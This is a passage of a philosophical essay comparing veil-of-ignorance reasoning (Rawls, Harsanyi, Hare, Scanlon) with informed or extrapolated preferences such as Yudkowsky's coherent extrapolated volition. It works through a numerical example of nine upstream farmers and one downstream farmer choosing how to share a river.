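In the village with the poisoned well, we can correct the villagers' preferences before or after giving the chooser an equal chance of being each villager. Correcting the preferences changes the utilities and the equal chance sets the probabilities, so the order doesn't affect the answer as long as nobody decides until both steps are complete. But if the villagers had to make a binding choice behind the veil before anyone tested the water, they would keep the well.

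Rawls avoids part of this problem by giving the parties general knowledge before they choose. They would know that people can be badly wrong about what is safe, even if they did not know about this well. They learn the facts about their own society later, when they can use them to write laws but not to change the principles.

Self-knowledge is harder to combine with a veil. Fred cannot examine his hatred of Steve if he doesn't know he is Fred. If we told him enough about his own motives to correct them, he would recognize himself, and the veil would no longer work. So it is better to correct Fred's preferences before anyone chooses behind the veil. A chooser like Harsanyi's, who doesn't know which person they will be, can then consider Fred's corrected preferences along with everyone else's.

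The disadvantage is that Fred knows who he is during the correction. If he has any say in the method, he may pick one that leaves his favourite beliefs alone, much as a rich man might study only economists who oppose taxes. A veil would help here too, by making people choose the method without knowing whose views it will change. They could then learn the facts and examine their motives as themselves, and a second veil could hide their identities again when someone combines the results. Yudkowsky's deletion of names partly serves the purpose of the first veil, but CEV has no equivalent of the second, because people's extrapolated selves still know which wishes are their own.

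Yudkowsky does discuss the order of steps within the extrapolation. The AI first asks which of his desires Fred wants it to count, then asks what those desires recommend. It needs a definition of wisdom before it can find a wiser Fred, so it cannot begin by asking him for one. It can instead ask a Fred who knows more and thinks faster what wisdom is, and use his answer in the next round. If Fred is still partial in the early rounds, he may define wisdom in a way that makes his partiality look wise.

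Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences should come after the correction, because new information can create such preferences as well as remove them. A man who wants his neighbour punished for a theft may stop wanting this when he learns the neighbour is innocent. But a woman content with her salary may learn that a colleague earns more and, out of envy, begin to want the colleague's pay cut. If we excluded antisocial preferences before she found out, we would miss hers.

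## When the two could reach the same verdict

People choosing behind a veil of ignorance and people choosing with better information can reach the same verdict, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because they share a mistake.

### Ten farms on one river

Nine farmers live upstream on a river, and a tenth lives downstream. Under a plan called Drain, the upstream farmers take as much water as they like. Under a plan called Share, they leave enough for the tenth farmer to stay in business. The table shows everyone's utility.

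| | Each of the nine upstream | The one downstream | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Share | 8 | 6 | 7.8 |

Someone who follows maximin behind a veil picks Share, because its worst position is worth 6 and Drain's is worth 1. Harsanyi's chooser, who has a one-in-ten chance of owning each farm, picks Drain, because its expected value is 9.1 and Share's is 7.8.

Now the veil is removed and the farmers are told all the facts. If they are selfish, nine want Drain and one wants Share. If they give everyone equal weight, all ten want Drain, because its total is 91 and Share's is 78.

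Informed farmers could also agree on Share. Suppose each upstream farmer adds to their own utility w times the utility of the tenth farmer. Drain is then worth 10 + w to them, and Share is worth 8 + 6w. They prefer Share when:

8 + 6w > 10 + w, which means w > 0.4

The tenth farmer wants Share anyway, so all ten pick it once w exceeds 0.4.

Upstream farmers who care about the tenth farmer half as much as about themselves choose Share, while perfectly impartial farmers choose Drain, because the first group ignore one another's losses. Each of them compares their own loss of 2 with half of her gain of 5, while an impartial farmer counts all nine losses, which come to 18. If the upstream farmers cared equally about all their neighbours, they would prefer Drain however much they cared. The tenth farmer would join them if she gave each of the nine more than about 0.28 of the weight she gives herself.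 Caring more about others can therefore lead informed people to either plan, depending on whom they care about.

### Agreeing on a mistake

Suppose everyone falsely believes that Drain would leave the tenth farmer with 6. A chooser with an equal chance of being any farmer would then expect 9.6 from Drain and 7.8 from Share, and so prefer Drain. Under maximin the plans tie, because the worst-off farmer seems to get 6 in both. Rawls breaks such ties by looking at the next-worst-off, who get 10 under Drain and 8 under Share, so a follower of maximin picks Drain too.

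The selfish upstream farmers also want Drain, and the tenth farmer has no reason to object. Everyone accepts the plan, and she ends up with 1. When choosers rely on the same false belief, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

### What the example leaves out

Rawls would not use maximin to choose an irrigation plan, since his principles apply to the basic structure of society and use primary goods as the basis of comparison. The parties behind his veil would not know that nine out of ten farms were upstream.

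The example is closer to Rawls's subject if the plans are two systems of property, one in which landowners own whatever water crosses their land and one in which everyone along the river has a claim to it. The numbers would then have to represent people's shares of primary goods over a whole life. Even so, Rawls's argument for maximin would apply only if a life at 1 were hardly acceptable and people cared little about getting more than 6.

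The example also assumes that someone can measure how well each farmer is doing. In *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow asks how we can know enough about other people's welfare to apply a principle of justice. He also argues that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a utilitarianism that is modest about what we can know. If nobody can tell whether the tenth farmer loses 5 or 20, finding out may matter more than choosing between adding and averaging.

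### Conditions for agreement

Informed people and veiled choosers can agree reliably only if the veiled choosers know general facts, such as what happens to a farm without water.

The informed people need motives that are already impartial, but they cannot simply want whatever other people want. As Rawls points out, if everyone votes to do what everyone else wants, nothing gets settled. The farmers need interests of their own before they can weigh those interests fairly.

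To reach the same verdict, the choosers behind the veil must also treat risk the way the informed judges treat inequality. A cautious chooser gives extra weight to the worst position because they might end up in it. An informed judge knows who will end up there, so faces no such risk, but must still decide whether the worst-off person deserves extra weight.

Buchak's formula, with p as the 0.9 chance of living upstream, shows how much caution it takes to change the verdict.

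| Attitude to risk | Value of Drain | Value of Share |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 9.10 | 7.80 |
| r(p) = p² | 8.29 | 7.62 |
| r(p) = p³ | 7.56 | 7.46 |
| r(p) = p⁴ | 6.90 | 7.31 |

Only the most cautious of these choosers picks Share. That chooser gives the worst place about 34% of the total weight, although the chance of landing in it is 10%. An informed judge who weighted people the same way would count the tenth farmer nearly five times as much as each of the others. If the judge counted everyone equally, the judge and the chooser would disagree, even though both were impartial and knew the facts.

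None of this matters when one plan is better for everyone. If a third plan gave the upstream farmers 11 and the tenth farmer 7, all the choosers would take it, including the selfish ones.

Compensation can sometimes bring people close to this. Suppose the farmers adopt Drain, but each of the nine upstream farmers pays the tenth, which lowers the payer's utility by 0.6 and raises hers by 0.6. The nine then have 9.4 each and she has 6.4, so everyone does better than under Share. The worst place is worth more than 6, and the average is still 9.1. But the selfish upstream farmers would rather have Drain without paying. They would pay only if she had a right to the water or could veto the plan, so the farmers need a rule about her rights before they can agree to this.

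### Hare's equivalence claim

Hare thought that ideal observers and people choosing behind a veil would reach much the same conclusions. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning* (1972), he claimed a "practical equivalence" between five theories, including ideal observer theory, rational contractor theory and his own. He argued that they were equivalent because they all require an impartial calculation of consequences and the use of universal principles.

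He put this more cautiously in his 1973 review of Rawls. In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he recalls finding "close formal similarities" between the theories when he wrote the review. He had also argued that theories of this form lead naturally to a kind of utilitarianism, and that Rawls avoided it only by relying heavily on intuitions.

Hare's method explains why he saw the similarity. An upstream farmer imagines occupying all ten positions, one after another in random order, with the desires each person would have if they were fully informed and unconfused. She sets her own desires aside except when she reaches her own farm. Then she recommends one plan for everyone in a situation like this. She recommends Drain because she has imagined nine lives at 10 and one at 1.

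She knows who she is throughout, but the method has the effect of a thin veil because it gives no position special treatment. If she believes that God gave the water to the upstream families, that ideal counts only as one person's desire among ten.

Her verdict matches those of Harsanyi's chooser and of an observer who sympathizes equally with everyone, but not that of someone who follows maximin. So when the number of people is fixed, an observer who adds up utilities agrees with a contractor who averages them, but not with every rational contractor.

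Rawls grants that an ideal observer could agree with his parties, but denies that the parties would adopt a perfectly sympathetic observer's approval as their standard. Each party has definite interests to protect, without knowing what they are, and no desire to increase total satisfaction. Unlike the parties, the sympathetic observer takes no risk, because they imagine being certain to live every life.

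Rawls also distinguishes making an agreement from making a choice. Someone who gambles can plan to get out of trouble if it goes badly, but someone who makes an agreement has to accept the result, so they cannot honestly agree to a principle that might lead to something they could not accept. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping agreements the "strains of commitment". A party who knew that they would fight Drain if they turned out to live downstream could not agree to it just because nine farms out of ten were upstream. The observer makes no agreement and so does not face this constraint, but the difference matters little if life at 1 is bearable.

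Rawls's other argument could bring the theories closer together. The parties know that everyone will live under public principles. He thinks people who are already badly off will find it harder to believe in their own worth if society openly lowers their prospects for other people's benefit. An ideal observer can take this into account by adjusting the utilities.

Suppose a public rule allowing the majority to ruin one farmer makes the other nine afraid of being next, which lowers each one's utility by 2. Drain's average falls to 7.3, below Share's 7.8, so the observer and Harsanyi's chooser now prefer Share as well. Rawls allows that average utility might be highest in a society that publicly follows his principles. He says this would not make him a utilitarian, since utility would not be the public standard. The two theories would still recommend the same institutions.

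The London Review of Books' review of *Moral Thinking*, Hare's later book on the subject, challenges the step from universal prescription to utilitarianism. We could reach a universal prescription by asking what any person would have reason to do in a given situation, and the answer might permit people to give extra weight to their own concerns. The ten farmers could all accept the universal principle that everyone may put their own farm first, and still want different plans.

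### An informed agreement without a veil

In another chapter of *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, T. M. Scanlon describes how informed people could agree on Share without a veil. He starts with people who know everything about their own situations and take no interest in one another. He then gives each of them a desire to find principles that nobody with the same desire could reasonably reject.

The tenth farmer objects to Drain because it leaves her with 1 instead of 6. Each of the nine upstream farmers objects to Share because it gives them 8 instead of 10. Scanlon compares complaints one at a time and does not add up the nine smaller ones, so hers looks stronger. He does not think the worst-off person's complaint must always win, though. If she had 7 under Drain and 7.1 under Share, her complaint would be weak.

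Scanlon also explains why everybody accepting a plan may not be enough. If the tenth farmer cared a great deal about her neighbours, she might accept Drain for their sake. He would not call this unreasonable, but his test is whether she could reasonably refuse, and he would say she could. Ten informed and generous people could therefore all agree to a plan that fails his test.

On his account, a veil would make no difference when everyone has good reason to accept a principle, because I then have reason to accept it even if I do not know who I am. But the reverse is not true. Drain may be the best bet for a self-interested person who could own any of the farms, yet the person who ends up downstream may still have good reason to reject it.

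### Whether informed people would adopt a veil

Scanlon regards the veil as a useful check for people who tend to take their own advantages more seriously than other people's losses. An informed farmer who wanted to be fair but distrusted her own judgment would have good reason to use it.

Selfish farmers would first work out which outcome each veil would produce. The nine would refuse a veil with maximin, which would leave each of them 2 worse off, but would welcome one with equal chances, which would give them Drain. The tenth farmer would want the opposite. They would then have the same argument as before, but about which veil to use. Rawls expected fully informed people to be unanimous only in obvious cases, and this case is not obvious.

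The farmers would find it easier to agree if they took turns farming downstream. Suppose each spends one year in ten there. Over ten years, Drain gives each farmer a total of 91 and Share gives each 78, so even selfish farmers who know who they are choose Drain, provided they can survive the bad year. Real uncertainty about the future can have a similar effect. If the farmers expect a flood to change the river's course and cannot tell where it will go, each has a selfish reason to care what happens to the farm with the least water.

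People cannot take turns being born poor, and most adults already know which family they were born into. A rich man who knows his wealth is secure has no selfish reason to accept the veil of ignorance.

### Whether veiled parties would accept extrapolated volition

The reverse question is whether people behind a veil would choose to live under an AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Rawls's parties would have strong reasons to refuse, because they want public principles that rest on simple facts. Suppose an AI told the tenth farmer that she would approve of Drain if she knew more and had thought longer. She could not check this prediction about her own mind, and she would find it hard to dispute.

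The parties must also have reason to believe that they can keep their agreement. Since nobody can say in advance what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would recommend, they could not tell whether they would be able to keep an agreement to follow it. Rawls also gives them a "highest-order interest" in staying free to revise their aims, so they might not want an AI to act on its forecast of how they would revise them.

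Harsanyi's chooser has fewer reasons to object. Harsanyi already wanted to count informed preferences, and the chooser would accept CEV if it offered higher expected utility than the alternatives. But the chooser would need to know how the AI combined people's wishes. If the AI added up gains and losses, Drain would win by 18 to 5. If it acted only when there was no strong opposition, the tenth farmer's objection might stop it from imposing Drain. But if the upstream farmers were already taking all the water, an AI that did nothing would leave her with 1.

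Rawls's parties might accept a smaller role for extrapolation. Rawls admits that applying the difference principle precisely usually takes more information than we can expect to have. Once the parties had fixed the principles, an AI could help legislators by predicting how each law would affect the worst-off and what the worst-off would want if they understood it. It could not use those predictions to replace the principles. Yudkowsky would worry that the principles were wrong and that nobody could correct them, but a constitution could let citizens change them by a public procedure.

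### Whether reflection brings people together

If informed people all came to care impartially about one another, they would have less need of a veil. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that we should not expect people to converge in this way. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. The essay asks whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about.

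There is some reason to hope for agreement. People with very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes depend partly on facts. The essay also cites the World Values Survey, in which societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values, and from concern with survival towards self-expression, as they grow richer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people may agree on health and wealth mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants them to get what they prefer will both support hospitals. Their agreement may not last if far more advanced technology lets them pursue their aims much further. The first might then want to create endless bliss in minds that have hardly any preferences, which the second could find worthless.

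Some past agreement may also have come from pressure rather than reflection. In 1890, after the US government pressured the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other moral progress happened because mistreated groups organised and spoke for themselves, which chickens cannot do.

Even if reflection did make people impartial, they might not act on the result. The Forethought essay gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They may suspect that after years of moral reflection they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. The authors suspect that many people would see their idealized selves as alien, much as Carlsmith saw galaxy Joe.

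The essay argues that the problem remains whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people might find them strange and avoid learning them, or learn them and not care. If there are not, each person's reflection depends on where they start and which arguments persuade them, so it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who both wanted to maximize happiness might disagree about which experiences were best.

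These are good reasons to doubt that people would agree on the best possible future, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern. A decision about the river requires much less agreement. People with opposite ideas of a perfect world could both want to stop someone from losing her farm, just as both supported hospitals. The essay accepts that different views may share many early priorities and diverge only later. Its evidence comes from history and from arguments about human motives, since nobody has reflected for as long, or with as much help, as CEV would require.

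Wealth might bring people closer to agreement even if their values stayed the same. Suppose the nine upstream farmers become so rich that sharing the water lowers each one's utility by only 0.5. Share is then worth 9.5 to each of them and 6 to the tenth farmer, so its average is 9.15, just above Drain's 9.1. Choosers behind both veils now pick Share, and so do informed people who count everyone equally. The upstream farmers would also pick it if they gave the tenth farmer's utility more than a tenth of the weight they gave their own.

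The Forethought essay makes a similar argument about altruism in a very rich world, but warns against relying on it. People may keep wanting more for themselves, such as whole galaxies. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, which the essay estimates is 6% of the income from their wealth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who still disagree. If one group wanted a pleasant, familiar society in our galaxy and another wanted to fill distant galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both could get nearly everything they wanted. But a group could also threaten to create something others hate unless they meet its demands. As with Braithwaite's trumpeter, a veil would remove the advantage of such threats, but more information would not.

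### Whether CEV needs a veil to cohere

In an online discussion of CEV, one participant argued that people's extrapolated wishes would not cohere unless they chose behind a veil of ignorance. On this view, people support harsh laws against women or gay people because they know they won't be harmed themselves. Behind a veil, everyone would have about an even chance of being a woman, so hardly anyone would vote to deny women equal rights. The participant concluded that CEV with a veil would be very liberal.

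Others replied that some people sincerely believe unequal roles are good for women or part of God's plan. These people would judge a woman's life by that belief, so they could choose the same society from behind the veil. After all, some women campaigned against votes for women.

The participant who proposed the veil suggested testing such beliefs with a simulation. People would design a society and then spend days or years in it as randomly chosen members. They could change the design after each stay and would keep going back until their preferences settled. They would then enter the society permanently, without choosing who they would be.

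A man who thought women were content to obey their husbands would find out what it was like to have to obey one. If he still favoured the arrangement, he would have to accept an even chance of living under it as a woman. This would test both his beliefs and his partiality. He might still disagree with other informed people about how much risk to take, as the choosers who compared Drain and Share did, so a veil would not guarantee coherence either.
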